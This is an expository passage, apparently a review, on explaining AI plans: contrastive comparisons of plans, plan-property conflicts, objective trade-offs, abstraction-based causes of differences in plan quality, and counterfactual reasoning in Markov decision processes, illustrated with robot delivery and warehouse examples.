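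A chain to the goal doesn't always show that an action is well-justified, either. In *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies*, Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati (2023) note that even a redundant action can supply a fact that a later action uses, if that fact was already true or another action would have supplied it in time. Suppose the model lets Jerry set up a shelf that Tom has already set up. The marks would pass from Jerry's set-up to the next unloading and on to the goal, even though Tom's set-up was enough, because Krarup and colleagues' encoding records where a fact came from but doesn't check whether it was already true.

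The figure of 29.003 is also a poor measure of what it costs to use shelf 4. Deleting the three unnecessary actions would save only half a minute, because Tom would then have to wait for Jerry to clear shelf 6. Most of the extra nine minutes comes from a different division of the work, in which Jerry begins by driving to shelf 1 without a pallet, which takes 12 minutes. The durations in the paper allow a much shorter plan for the same request. In the 23.004-minute plan, Jerry already carries pallet 1 past shelf 4 after Tom has set it up. If Jerry put the pallet down there and picked it up again, this would take 3.5 minutes, but Jerry spends 2 minutes of that plan waiting at shelf 5 anyway. The total would be about

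23 + 3.5 − 2 = 24.5.

That plan is just as pointless, but it is 4.5 minutes shorter than the one the planner found. A user who read the 29.003 as the time needed to use shelf 4 would be wrong about the time, and also wrong to think that the plan makes any real use of the shelf.

Fink and Yang proved that finding a perfectly justified version of a plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly for every long plan. They also describe a faster test that finds many unnecessary actions. It removes one action, then keeps removing actions that have become impossible until all the remaining ones are possible. If the remaining plan still reaches the goal, the first action was unnecessary. In the 29.003-minute plan, the test removes the set-up of shelf 4, then the unloading and the reloading there. Tom still holds the pallet and takes it to shelf 6, so the set-up was unnecessary.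 An explanation program could run this test on every alternative plan before showing the plan to the user.

Finding a plan in which the action has a use is harder. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* suggests that the planner keep searching under further constraints that rule out the other ways of reaching the goal, but leaves open how to choose those constraints. Krarup and colleagues outline one such search, which they had not built. The program would forbid one action from the unnecessary group, plan again and look for a new unnecessary group, repeating these steps until it found a plan with no such group or ran out of groups to try.

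Even a perfectly justified plan may not be one the user would want. Suppose Jerry unloads pallet 1 at shelf 4 and leaves, and Tom collects it there and takes it to shelf 6. Deleting the set-up of shelf 4 would break this plan, because neither robot carries the pallet the whole way. But the handover is unnecessary, since Jerry could have kept the pallet. Fink and Yang's standards test whether a plan would still work with fewer actions, not whether a different plan would be better.

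The delivery robot can run into the same difficulty. Suppose it can take a trolley at a cost of 1, and the user asks why it doesn't. The cheapest plan that includes taking the trolley leaves it standing and continues as before, for a total of

1 + 6 = 7.

If the user wants the parcel to travel on the trolley, the robot needs a different route, because the trolley does not fit into the short corridor. It takes the trolley down the long one, for a total of

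1 + 9 = 10.

The first answer suggests that the trolley adds 1 to the cost of the trip, but using it to carry the parcel adds 4. Stating the purpose in the request fixes this. "Carry the parcel on the trolley" describes the part of the plan that the user cares about, so simple inclusion is enough.

### Asking again

Users may not know how to word a request until they have seen a plan that meets it without doing what they wanted. In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, the user sees Tom pick up the pallet and put it back down, and objects that Tom should have taken it to its destination. The program turns this objection into a second request, requiring Tom to unload pallet 2 at shelf 1. In the new plan, which takes 21.505 minutes, Tom delivers the pallet.

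The time fell by two minutes, although the user seemed only to have added a requirement. But the new plan no longer meets the first request, which was for Tom to load the pallet instead of leaving for shelf 1. Tom now leaves for shelf 1, prepares it and comes back for the pallet. (Most of the time saved comes from Tom driving away from each shelf before the preparation is finished, which doesn't happen in any of the plans in the later paper.) The change suits this user, who cared about the delivery and not about when the pallet was loaded. A user who did care when it was loaded could easily miss that the first request was no longer met, so the program should list the requests that each plan satisfies.

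If the program does keep every request, the set of acceptable plans can only shrink. Write c* for the cost of the cheapest plan. When the encodings keep every plan that satisfies the requests,

c*(Π) ≤ c*(Π × φ₁) ≤ c*(Π × φ₁ × φ₂).

For the delivery robot, forbidding the key removes the lowest-cost route and raises the cost from 6 to 9. Forbidding the long corridor as well leaves only the stairs, at a cost of 12, and forbidding the stairs too leaves no plan. The order of the requests affects what the user learns from each one. Someone who starts by forbidding the long corridor gets the proposed plan back at a cost of 6, because it doesn't use that corridor, and learns nothing about the key.

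Krarup and colleagues describe the constrained problems as a tree, with the original problem at the root and a new branch for each added constraint. The user can drop earlier requests by returning to any point in the tree and adding a different constraint there. After seeing the cost of the stairs, for example, the user could go back to the original problem and ask about the trolley.

Users can also make repeated requests to express wishes that no single constraint captures. By forbidding an action in certain situations, a user in effect gives it a new precondition. For example, the robot may use the stairs only when its hands are free. Krarup and colleagues note that a user can isolate any valid plan by replacing one action after another until only that plan remains. A user who went that far would be writing the plan by hand, so the method is useful only if a few well-chosen requests are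 enough. No series of constraints can add a plan that the original problem didn't have.

Krarup and colleagues describe several ways the exchange can end. The user may accept the latest plan, return to the plan first proposed with a better understanding of it, settle on one in between, or reject them all. The program can't determine which has happened because it has no access to the user's own view of the problem, so a user stopping their questions is not evidence that the explanation convinced them.

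Someone who began by asking for a reason may thus end up, sensibly, with a different plan. The cost in the model may leave out something the user values. Suppose the user learns that the robot can manage without the key at an extra cost of 3, and a colleague needs the key that afternoon. The long corridor is then the better plan for this user, although it still has the higher cost in the model. The proposed plan may also not have been the best one even according to the model. Many planners stop before proving that their plan is optimal, and an added constraint can steer the search towards a plan with a lower cost. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) describe the same process in *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, where each new constraint can lead to a better plan, a worse plan or no plan at all.

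When the user prefers a plan that scores worse on the planner's metric, the planning model still doesn't include the user's reason. The constraint applies to one problem, with one starting state and one goal, and Krarup and colleagues caution that it may not produce a satisfactory plan for another. If the colleague needs the key every afternoon, tomorrow the robot will again propose to fetch it unless somebody adds this need to the model.

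## Describing the difference between two plans

Once the planner has produced an alternative plan, the program has to tell the user how that plan differs from the proposed one. Without the key, the delivery robot takes the long corridor, and the plan's cost is 9 instead of 6. A program could describe this as a change of actions, a sacrifice required by every route without the key that stays within the cost limit, a trade of one objective for another, or an effect of the locked door.

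### Listing the changed actions

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* defines the comparison of a proposed plan π with an alternative plan π′ as a list with four parts:

comparison(π, π′) = ⟨existing, removed, added, diffcost⟩

Existing actions occur in both plans, removed actions only in π, and added actions only in π′. The last part is the cost of π′ minus the cost of π. For the robot, there are no existing actions. The removed actions are fetching the key, unlocking the door and taking the short corridor. The added action is taking the long corridor, and the cost difference is 3.

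The warehouse plans show what such a list can miss. The user wanted Tom to deliver pallet 2, and the resulting plan takes 21.505 minutes, compared with 20.003 for the proposed one. Tom no longer drives to shelf 2, and Jerry no longer loads pallet 2, takes it to shelf 1 and unloads it. Instead, Tom drives back to shelf 6 and makes that delivery. The four removed actions take

4 + 2 + 4 + 1.5 = 11.5

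minutes, and so do the four added ones. The changed actions therefore don't account for the extra minute and a half.

The delay comes from two of the nine actions counted as existing in the list. In the proposed plan, Jerry sets off from shelf 5 after 8 minutes to unload pallet 1 at shelf 6. In the alternative plan, Jerry sets off after 17 minutes, because Tom needs shelf 6 and the model keeps a shelf closed until the departing robot has reached its next one. Jerry's unloading is then the last action to finish. The list shows the user that the alternative plan takes 1.502 minutes longer, but not that this is because two robots can't share a shelf.

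*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* acknowledges that the list doesn't show causes. It suggests a graph that links each action to the actions and goals it supports, with added actions in red and removed ones in blue. Larger plans would need some simplification first. When Krarup and colleagues tested the method, users also wanted more than highlighted differences.

### Turning the list into sentences

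*Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that explains in words how two plans differ. It stores facts about each plan in an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them. The program works out which plan has a lower cost, a shorter expected duration or fewer tasks. It then collects the facts about both plans, drops those they share and joins the rest into sentences.

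In their example, someone asks a robot for a drink without saying which. The robot compares a plan to bring tea, which has six tasks and a cost of 27, with a plan to bring cola, which has eight tasks and a cost of 59. The narrative begins, "'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than 'bringing cola'."

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues measured the length of these narratives for 30 pairs of plans for problems from planning competitions. They compared the results with those of an earlier program that describes each plan separately.

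| Level of detail | Separate descriptions (seconds) | Contrastive narrative (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between the two plans | 5.25 | 8.68 |
| Also facts about each plan | 170.55 | 101.00 |
| Also facts about the things those facts mention | 782.80 | 258.85 |

The figures are average speaking times, which Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues estimated from word counts at 160 words per minute. They did not test the narratives on listeners. At the lowest level, the contrastive narrative is longer than the earlier program's because that program reports only that both things are plans. At the highest level, it is still about 690 words long, which they consider too long for a conversation. They suggest starting with the short version or restricting the narrative to qualities such as cost. In the drinks example, this restriction cuts the number of facts from 15 to 7.

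Dropping shared facts works only if the program recognises them. The narrative about the drinks lists "T5-give object" as part of the tea plan and "T7-give object" as part of the cola plan, although in both the robot hands over a drink. The warehouse list has the opposite fault, since it shows Jerry's trip to shelf 6 as unchanged when it starts nine minutes later. A program that compares plans should match actions by what they do and report separately any whose timing has changed.

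### What every alternative gives up

A list of changes describes one alternative plan, and the user may be able to avoid some of the losses in it. Suppose the robot also carries a letter, which it can post in the short corridor at no extra cost. Posting it from the long corridor requires a detour of 1. The letter is optional, and the robot may spend at most 10 on the trip. When the user asks for a plan without the key, the cheapest one takes the long corridor at 9 and leaves the letter unposted. The user might conclude that lending out the key means giving up the letter, but the robot could post it for a total of

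9 + 1 = 10,

which is within the limit.

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, study explanations that avoid this mistake by making claims about all the alternatives. The method, which Eifler and others introduced in 2020, starts from a fixed set of *plan properties*, conditions that a plan either satisfies or doesn't, such as "the robot posts the letter". Let P be the set of all plans that achieve the mandatory goals within the cost limit. A property p *entails* not-q in plan space if

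every plan in P that satisfies p fails to satisfy q.

The program can then answer "Why does the plan not satisfy p?" with "Because then you would have to give up q."

With a limit of 10, leaving the key entails using the long corridor, because the stairs require 12, but it doesn't entail leaving the letter unposted. It entails both if the limit drops to 9 and neither if the limit rises to 12, since the robot can then take the stairs or post the letter from the long corridor.

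A claim about all alternatives is stronger than a claim about one because a single plan can show that two wishes are compatible but not that they conflict. The plan with the unposted letter proved only that the robot could leave both the key and the letter alone. To prove a conflict, the program has to show that no plan within the given limit satisfies both wishes. The user then knows that asking for more plans within that limit won't help.

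The program does this work in advance by finding every *minimal unsolvable goal subset*. This is a set of properties that no plan in P satisfies together, although the conflict disappears if the user drops any one of them. With a limit of 9, the robot's problem has two such sets:

- leave the key and post the letter;
- leave the key and avoid the long corridor.

When the user asks why the plan doesn't satisfy p, the program looks up the sets that contain p and whose other members the current plan satisfies. If it finds several, the user has to give up something from each, so leaving the key here means losing the letter and using the long corridor. If p is compatible with everything the user has insisted on so far, the program answers that the user can have it as well. In one of Eifler and colleagues' test problems, a parent planning an afternoon asks why they can't go shopping before sports,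 and learns that they would then be unable to take their child to music school.

These answers helped people find better compromises in two of the three problems that Eifler and colleagues tested. But the number of sets can be large. A rover problem with 14 properties had 102 sets. The program also can't report a sacrifice unless someone listed it as a property, and it doesn't explain why two properties conflict, which Eifler and colleagues leave to future work. A user who learns that the key and the letter conflict at a limit of 9 might not realise that raising the limit by 1 would resolve the conflict.

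### Trading one objective for another

A plan can be better than another in one respect and worse in another. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues count a plan as better only if all its qualities are better. The robot's proposed plan has a lower cost than the plan that uses the long corridor, but it has three actions instead of one, so neither plan is better under this rule.

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, explain how an agent settles conflicts between its objectives. Their agent is a robot that crosses a building by following a policy in a Markov decision process. It tries to keep its travel time, expected number of collisions and intrusion on people in the building low. The planner weights these objectives and adds them into a single cost.

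To find alternatives, the program replans for each objective in turn, with an upper limit on that objective set below the current policy's value. It looks for a *Pareto-optimal* policy, one that no other policy can beat on one objective without doing worse on another. A limit just below the current value may produce an alternative too similar to the current policy to teach the user anything, while a much lower limit may be impossible to meet. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore allow a policy to exceed the limit at a penalty, as long as it still improves on the current value. They also exclude policies that choose between actions at random, which are harder to describe and less suitable for a task that the agent carries out once.

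The program then describes the alternative in a fixed pattern of sentences and shows it on a map. It states how much the alternative would improve some objectives and worsen others, and explains that the robot rejected it because the gain was not worth the loss. For example, the robot might reject a route that is 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions is 0.4 higher. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the program counts the places where the robot would be somewhat or very intrusive. If the policy already achieves the best possible value for an objective, the program reports that.

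These figures let the user work out something about the weights. If the two routes are equally intrusive, the robot's choice makes sense only if it treats one collision as at least as bad as a delay of

5 / 0.4 = 12.5 minutes.

A user who considers a collision as bad as a ten-minute delay would prefer the shorter route, because it saves 5 minutes and its extra collisions would count as only 4. In an experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, people who received such explanations were better at judging whether the robot's plan suited a given set of priorities. However, "not worth it" only reflects the weights that somebody gave the planner. It doesn't justify those weights or explain why the shorter route has more collisions.

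### Removing details until the difference disappears

If a user asks why a delivery uses Truck 1 instead of Truck 2, "Truck 2 has to take a longer route" is true but doesn't explain why the route is longer. The reason may be that Truck 2 is too heavy for a bridge. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, look for such reasons by *abstraction*, removing details from the planning model so that every plan that worked before still works and new ones may become possible. The program removes the same detail from the original problem and the constrained problem, then solves both again. Without the bridge's weight limit, either truck can take the short route and the two plans are equally good, so the weight limit is a cause of the difference.

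Equal costs are not enough, though. If the robot no longer had to collect the parcel, it could do nothing with or without the key, and both plans would cost 0. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, therefore use two measures. Let c be the cost of the proposed plan and c′ that of the alternative plan, and let c₁ and c₁′ be the corresponding costs after the change to the model. Then

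convergence = 1 − |c₁′ − c₁| / |c′ − c|

perturbation = (c − c₁) / c

Convergence is 1 when the difference disappears completely. Perturbation is 0 when the original problem costs as much to solve as before. The robot's costs are c = 6 and c′ = 9, and several changes to its model give these results:

| Change to the model | Cost with the key allowed | Cost without the key | Convergence | Perturbation |
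|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door is no obstacle | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Unlocking the door needs no key | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| The long corridor costs 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| The long corridor costs 7 | 6 | 7 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Fetching the key costs nothing | 4 | 9 | −0.67 | 0.33 |

The remaining difference can exceed the original one, although Krarup and colleagues state that it can't. In the last row, making the key free to fetch helps only the plan that uses it, so the difference grows from 3 to 5.

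The corridor that costs 6 raises a more serious difficulty. It scores best on both measures, so the preferred explanation would be that doing without the key costs more because the alternative corridor is long. A user who has compared the plans already knows most of this. The locked door is more informative but scores worse, because removing it also lowers the cost of the original trip. The measures test whether a detail accounts for the difference between the plans and ignore whether it would tell the user anything new.

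Finding the right detail can also take a while. A program may have to remove several details at once, and every combination it tries requires solving two planning problems. In their companion paper on the search, Krarup and colleagues tested problems with between 22 and 66 possible abstractions. They save time by ignoring the order in which the program removes details and by not adding details to a combination that already works. They also have the program start with the changes that alter the original plan least. Where the searches succeeded, this reduced the average time to the first suitable explanation from 323 seconds to 218. That is still a long wait for an answer, and most of it is spent solving the planning problems.

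### How people explain a worse plan

The 2026 study tested whether people explain such differences in a similar way. Krarup and colleagues recruited 20 English speakers online and gave each four planning problems, in words and pictures, with an optimal plan for each problem. The problems concerned a delivery, a satellite that takes images, the building of two houses and a rover that collects data. For each problem, the participants imagined two constraints, one at a time, that made the plan worse or left no possible plan, and explained why each had that effect, which produced 160 explanations in total.

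In the delivery problem, a driver takes meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. With a refrigerated truck, the best route goes to the grocer first, which takes 10 minutes, and then to the butcher, which takes 15. In an unrefrigerated truck, the meat spoils after 21 minutes, so the driver has to go to the butcher first, which takes 20 minutes, and then to the grocer, which raises the total driving time from 25 minutes to 35. Several participants cited the missing refrigeration or the 21-minute limit, and others simply cited the longer journey.

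Two coders classified 123 of the 160 explanations as causal and 37 as descriptive. They also translated each reason a participant gave into an abstraction by identifying the corresponding detail of the planning model, and tested the effect of removing that detail. They found 265 abstractions in 151 of the explanations. Most concerned the preconditions of actions (114) or their durations (101).

| Effect of removing the detail | Abstractions |
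|---|---|
| Difference disappears, original cost unchanged | 127 |
| Difference disappears, original cost falls | 32 |
| Difference shrinks | 58 |
| No effect on the difference | 48 |

Krarup and colleagues conclude that people rely heavily on abstraction. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the coders classified every reason they could as an abstraction. Someone who says that the meat would spoil names a relevant fact but may never have imagined meat that doesn't spoil. Only 0.4% of the text in the explanations drew on the plans for a simplified problem. The study does show that people asked to explain a worse plan usually go beyond describing it and name a feature of the problem, most often one that matters.

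The 151 explanations give less support to the recommendation to use as few abstractions as possible, since 71 contained one abstraction and 80 contained two or more. Some of the abstractions that only shrank the difference may also belong together. For example, big houses require more iron, which takes longer to gather, load, move and unload, and each step accounts for part of the delay. The coders tested every abstraction separately, so they would have missed a complete explanation made up of such parts.

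The 48 abstractions with no effect are a reason not to imitate people too closely. More than half came from one question about the satellite, where participants often blamed the delay on switching on and calibrating a second instrument. The satellite can do this during other actions, so it wasn't the cause. A program that tests each detail before naming it can avoid this mistake.

### Choosing a description

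The best description depends on what the user has to decide. Someone who must approve or supervise the alternative plan needs the list of changed actions, including those moved to another time. The list requires no further planning, so it is also a good first answer when the user's purpose is unknown.

A user who is deciding whether to lend out the key and also cares about the letter could give up the letter unnecessarily if they see only one alternative plan. They need to know what they would lose under every plan that does without the key and stays within budget. If several plans are within budget but differ in speed and collision risk, the decision depends on the user's priorities, so they need the gains and losses as separate figures.

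A building manager can change the problem itself, so the program should look for causes, but only among details the manager can do something about. The long corridor scores best in the table, but nobody is going to shorten it. The manager can leave the door open, which also makes the robot's ordinary trip easier. The table counts that effect as perturbation, but in this case it is a benefit.

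## Chance events and learned policies

The comparisons so far assumed that each action has a known result. Suppose instead that the short corridor is crowded on one trip in five, and that a crowd adds 10 to the cost. The robot sees the crowd only after it has entered the corridor, when it can no longer turn back. The proposed plan then costs 6 on most trips and 16 on the others, for an expected cost of

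0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 16 = 8.

The long corridor is never crowded and always costs 9.

### Looking forward and looking back

A user can ask a *forward* question, about what to expect if the agent does B, or a *backward* question, about what would have happened in this particular episode if the agent had done B. The two answers can favor different plans and both be true. For example, a user who asks before the trip why the robot doesn't take the long corridor should hear that it costs 1 more on average. If the robot then meets a crowd and the user asks whether the long corridor would have been better, the answer is yes, because it would have cost 9 and the actual trip cost 16.

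Someone choosing tomorrow's route needs the forward answer, while someone investigating why today's parcel was late needs the backward one. Confusing the two can make a sound decision look like a mistake. If the manager responded to the crowd by always sending the robot down the long corridor, each trip would cost 1 more on average. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, likewise point out that actions chosen by an optimal policy can be suboptimal in retrospect.

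A program needs only the probabilities in the Markov decision process to answer a forward question, but backward questions can require more. The trade-off explanations described earlier, which compare expected times and collisions, are forward claims.

### Why probabilities do not settle a backward claim

The backward question about the long corridor was easy because that corridor always costs the same. Now add a side corridor behind the same door. A trip through it costs 7 in total, and it too is crowded on one trip in five, which adds 10. Its expected cost before the trip is

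7 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.

Suppose the robot took the short corridor and met a crowd. How much better or worse the side corridor would have been on that trip depends on how crowding in the two corridors is related. The table gives the probabilities for three possible buildings.

| | Crowds are independent | Crowds always come together | Crowds never come together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both corridors crowded | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0 |
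| Only the short corridor crowded | 0.16 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Only the side corridor crowded | 0.16 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Neither crowded | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a crowd in the side corridor, given one in the short corridor | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected cost of the side corridor on that trip | 9 | 17 | 7 |

The corridors might all be crowded at the same time if a meeting has just ended, or never at the same time if a single tour group is walking through the building. In all three buildings, each corridor is crowded on one trip in five. The robot enters only one corridor per trip, so its records would look the same in each building, however many trips it made. A camera in each corridor would show whether the crowds coincide, but a Markov decision process contains only the outcome probabilities for each action taken alone.

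To answer the backward question, a program needs a *structural causal model*. This treats the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and a hidden chance factor, which here is the set of corridors that are crowded. The program works out which values of the chance factor fit what happened, changes the action, and computes the result with those values. If crowds are independent, for example, the observed crowd leaves the two rows with probabilities 0.04 and 0.16. The side corridor is then crowded with probability

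0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2.

Repeating this for every step of an episode gives a *counterfactual MDP*, a Markov decision process whose probabilities reflect what actually happened. If the agent takes the same action in the same state as before, it always gets the same result.

### Changing a few actions in a past episode

Tsirtsis and colleagues use counterfactual MDPs to find a few actions that, if changed, would have improved the outcome of an episode. For example, a doctor whose patient did not recover might want to know which few treatment decisions could have changed the outcome.

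To get a single answer, they adopt a particular causal model, the *Gumbel-Max* model, from earlier work by Oberst and Sontag. Every possible next state *s* receives the score

log P(s | current state, action) + Uₛ

where Uₛ is a random number from a skewed distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The state with the highest score is the one that occurs. With this distribution, each state wins exactly as often as its probability requires. To look back, the program draws many sets of random numbers that fit the observed result (1,000 in their experiments), puts in the probabilities for the alternative action, and counts how often each state wins.

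Tsirtsis and colleagues favour this model because it has a property called *counterfactual stability*. Changing the action can change the outcome only if it multiplies the new outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. For example, suppose a patient improved after one treatment, and another treatment would have made improvement more likely and every other result less likely. The model then implies that the patient would also have improved under the other treatment.

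This can make the answer depend on how the designer described the states. Suppose the designer uses the same two states, "crowded" and "clear", for both corridors. Both actions then have the same probabilities, so the same random numbers select the same state, and the side corridor would have cost 17. If each corridor has its own "crowded" and "clear" states, the observed crowd gives no information about the random numbers for the side corridor, and the answer is 9. A designer could easily choose either description without realising that it implies a claim about how crowds arise.

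Tsirtsis and colleagues allow at most *k* of the actions to change, which keeps the alternative close to what happened. Because the changed actions may lead to different states by chance, their algorithm produces a policy rather than a fixed list of actions. The policy chooses each action based on the state, the time and the number of changes already made.

The algorithm uses *dynamic programming*, which solves a long problem by first solving its shorter parts. It begins with the last step and works backwards. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last *r* steps, starting from state *s*, with at most *c* changes left. If *a* is the action the agent actually took at that step, keeping it is worth

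R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c)

and changing it to *b* is worth

R(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1).

R is the immediate reward, P is the counterfactual probability for that step, and the sums run over all next states s′. The algorithm takes the best of these options and records the action. When no changes are left, it has to keep *a*. The computing time is proportional to the number of actions, the number of steps, *k*, and the square of the number of states.

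On its crowded trip, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and took the short corridor, at a cost of 16. Taking the side corridor instead would have changed one action, and taking the long corridor would have changed all three, if two zero-cost waiting steps are added to make the sequences equally long. If crowding in the short and side corridors is independent, one change is enough to lower the expected cost to 9. If both corridors get crowded at the same time, the side corridor would have cost 17, so no single change helps and reaching 9 takes three changes. The number of changes the program reports therefore also depends on the causal model.

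Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the algorithm on the records of 73 patients from a clinical trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Each patient attended between 10 and 20 weekly sessions. The state was the severity of the patient's symptoms on a five-level scale, and the action was the session's theme, chosen from eleven. Lower severity earned a higher reward. Changing up to three themes improved the expected outcome by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients, and allowing more changes brought little further improvement.

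For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. Most of the changes were in three sessions, and the earliest came when the patient had begun to get worse again after a period of recovery. The algorithm recommended replacing some sessions on questioning negative thoughts with sessions on taking up pleasant activities. A clinical psychology researcher who had worked on the trial thought this was sensible, because patients with severe symptoms find it hard to work on their thoughts.

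Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most therapists' choices of theme were almost optimal in retrospect, but their results support only the weaker claim that there was little to improve according to their model. Several features of the study favour small estimated improvements. The researchers had at most 1,460 sessions from which to estimate the effects of eleven themes at five levels of severity. Their starting assumptions made small changes in severity likely after every theme, and their algorithm could not choose a theme that no therapist had used at the same level of severity. Counterfactual stability also tends to preserve the observed outcome when themes seem to have similar effects. The therapists may have chosen themes for reasons that the severity score leaves out, which could distort the estimates in either direction. Tsirtsis and colleagues caution that the usefulness of the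 explanations depends crucially on their causal model.

### Answers that hold for every causal model

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, compute the lowest and highest counterfactual probability over all the causal models that fit the Markov decision process, instead of choosing one model. An existing general method for computing these bounds has to consider every way in which chance could assign a next state to each combination of state and action. The therapy study's five states and eleven actions give 5⁵⁵ ways, or about 10³⁸. Lally and colleagues prove that simple formulas give the same bounds.

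Let *p* be the probability of the result that occurred, and let *q* be the ordinary probability of the result in question under the alternative action. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between

max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p).

After a crowded trip, *p* and *q* are both 0.2. The probability that the side corridor would have been crowded could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so its expected cost lies between 7 and 17. After a trip on which the short corridor was clear, *p* is 0.8. The probability of a crowd in the side corridor is then at most 0.25, and the expected cost lies between 7 and 9.5. The bounds are wider after an unlikely event, which is a drawback because unlikely events often prompt people to look back at what happened.

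In long episodes, wide bounds at each step can add up until the result is useless. Lally and colleagues therefore assume counterfactual stability and add another condition, *counterfactual monotonicity*. It requires that the outcome that occurred be no less likely in the counterfactual case than it ordinarily is, and that any outcome that could have occurred but didn't be no more likely. They motivate it with a three-state example in which the agent moved from state 0 to state 1 but could have ended in any of the three states. From state 1, it would ordinarily move to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. The Gumbel-Max model changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65, although states 0 and 2 had been equally likely in the observed move and neither had occurred. Monotonicity keeps them at 0.4 and 0.6.

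The tour group shows how the assumption can fail, because a crowd in the short corridor makes a crowd in the side corridor impossible. If the designer uses the same "crowded" state for both corridors, monotonicity rules out this building, and the two assumptions together give a cost of exactly 17, although the true cost is 7. With separate states, neither assumption has any effect and the range stays at 7 to 17. So the bounds are safe only if the assumptions suit the designer's description of the states. Lally and colleagues let users drop the assumptions when an expert considers them unsuitable.

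Their program uses the bounds to find the policy with the best worst-case reward. They compared this policy with the Gumbel-Max policy in five simulated tasks, using 100 observed episodes in each. Its average worst-case reward was higher in all five. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, it was 1,660, compared with −85 for Gumbel-Max. This is partly because only their method tries to maximise the worst case. When the researchers sampled causal models at random, the Gumbel-Max policy sometimes did better on average, for instance when the task was to improve a sepsis episode that had ended badly. The cautious policy suits someone who needs a claim that holds under any of the causal models, but it isn't necessarily the best guess about what would have happened.

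These bounds still require exact probabilities, which people seldom have. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) replace each probability with a range estimated from data. If all these ranges contain the true values with 90% confidence, the counterfactual bounds hold with the same confidence.

One experiment estimated the reward that a better policy would have earned in episodes recorded under a worse one. The better policy's true expected reward was 333. The table gives the average lower and upper bounds over 100 episodes.

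| Source of the probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated episodes | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 simulated episodes | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 simulated episodes | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

Most of the width comes from not knowing the causal model, so it remains even when the program has the exact probabilities, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. The smallest of these data sets has more than a hundred times as many episodes as the therapy study.

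The averages contain the true value of 333, as they should, but this isn't evidence for any particular causal model. Averaged over all episodes, correct backward answers must equal the forward answer. In the three buildings, the side corridor would have cost 9, 17 or 7 on trips when the short corridor was crowded, and 9, 7 or 9.5 on the others. If crowds come together, the average is

0.2 × 17 + 0.8 × 7 = 9,

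and the other two buildings also give 9. A causal model can pass this test and still be wrong about every single trip. In the 2025 experiments, the Gumbel-Max model passed a similar test.

The 2026 method also finds the fewest changes that guarantee a chosen expected reward under every model within the bounds. Suppose the robot's manager wants to know what would have kept the crowded trip's expected cost at or below 10. The side corridor requires only one change but might have cost 17, so the guarantee requires the long corridor, which takes three changes. The Gumbel-Max model with separate states puts the side corridor's expected cost at 9, so under that model one change would appear to be enough. In Lally and colleagues' simulations, Gumbel-Max also often underestimated the number of changes required.

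The number of changes needed also depends on what counts as a good enough outcome, such as avoiding an accident or completing the task. In one simulated episode, an agent on a grid walked into a fire. With one change, the agent moves back towards the start and usually avoids the fire, but it never reaches the goal. With two changes, it reaches the goal in over 60% of the counterfactual episodes.

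### Replaying a failure in a simulator

If a simulator is available, a program can run the episode again with different actions. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) does this for agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, which learn a policy from the rewards they receive. Gajcin and Dusparic developed it because many explanations describe a safer state without showing how the agent could have reached it. After a crash, for example, learning that the car would have been safe in the left lane doesn't help if another vehicle was blocking that lane.

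ACTER takes the last few actions before a failure and looks for a changed sequence that avoids it. It applies five criteria:

- *Validity*: the sequence avoids the failure when all chance events are the same as in the original episode.
- *Proximity*: the new actions are as similar as possible to the original ones.
- *Sparsity*: as few actions as possible change.
- *Stochastic uncertainty*: the sequence is likely to avoid the failure under other chance events too. Despite the name, a higher value is better.
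- *Recency*: the changes come as late as possible.

Validity concerns whether an alternative would have avoided failure on a particular past trip, while stochastic uncertainty concerns how likely it is to do so on future trips. Suppose the manager counts any trip that costs more than 10 as a failure. The long corridor fully meets both criteria. The side corridor is valid only if it was clear on the trip in question, but it avoids failure on 80% of trips.

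ACTER rejects every sequence that isn't valid and balances the other four criteria with an *evolutionary algorithm*, a search that imitates natural selection. The search starts from slightly altered copies of the failed sequence, then repeatedly combines and modifies them. In each round, it prioritises sequences that no other sequence matches or beats on every criterion and, among equally good ones, those least like the rest. The user can therefore get several options, such as braking or changing lanes.

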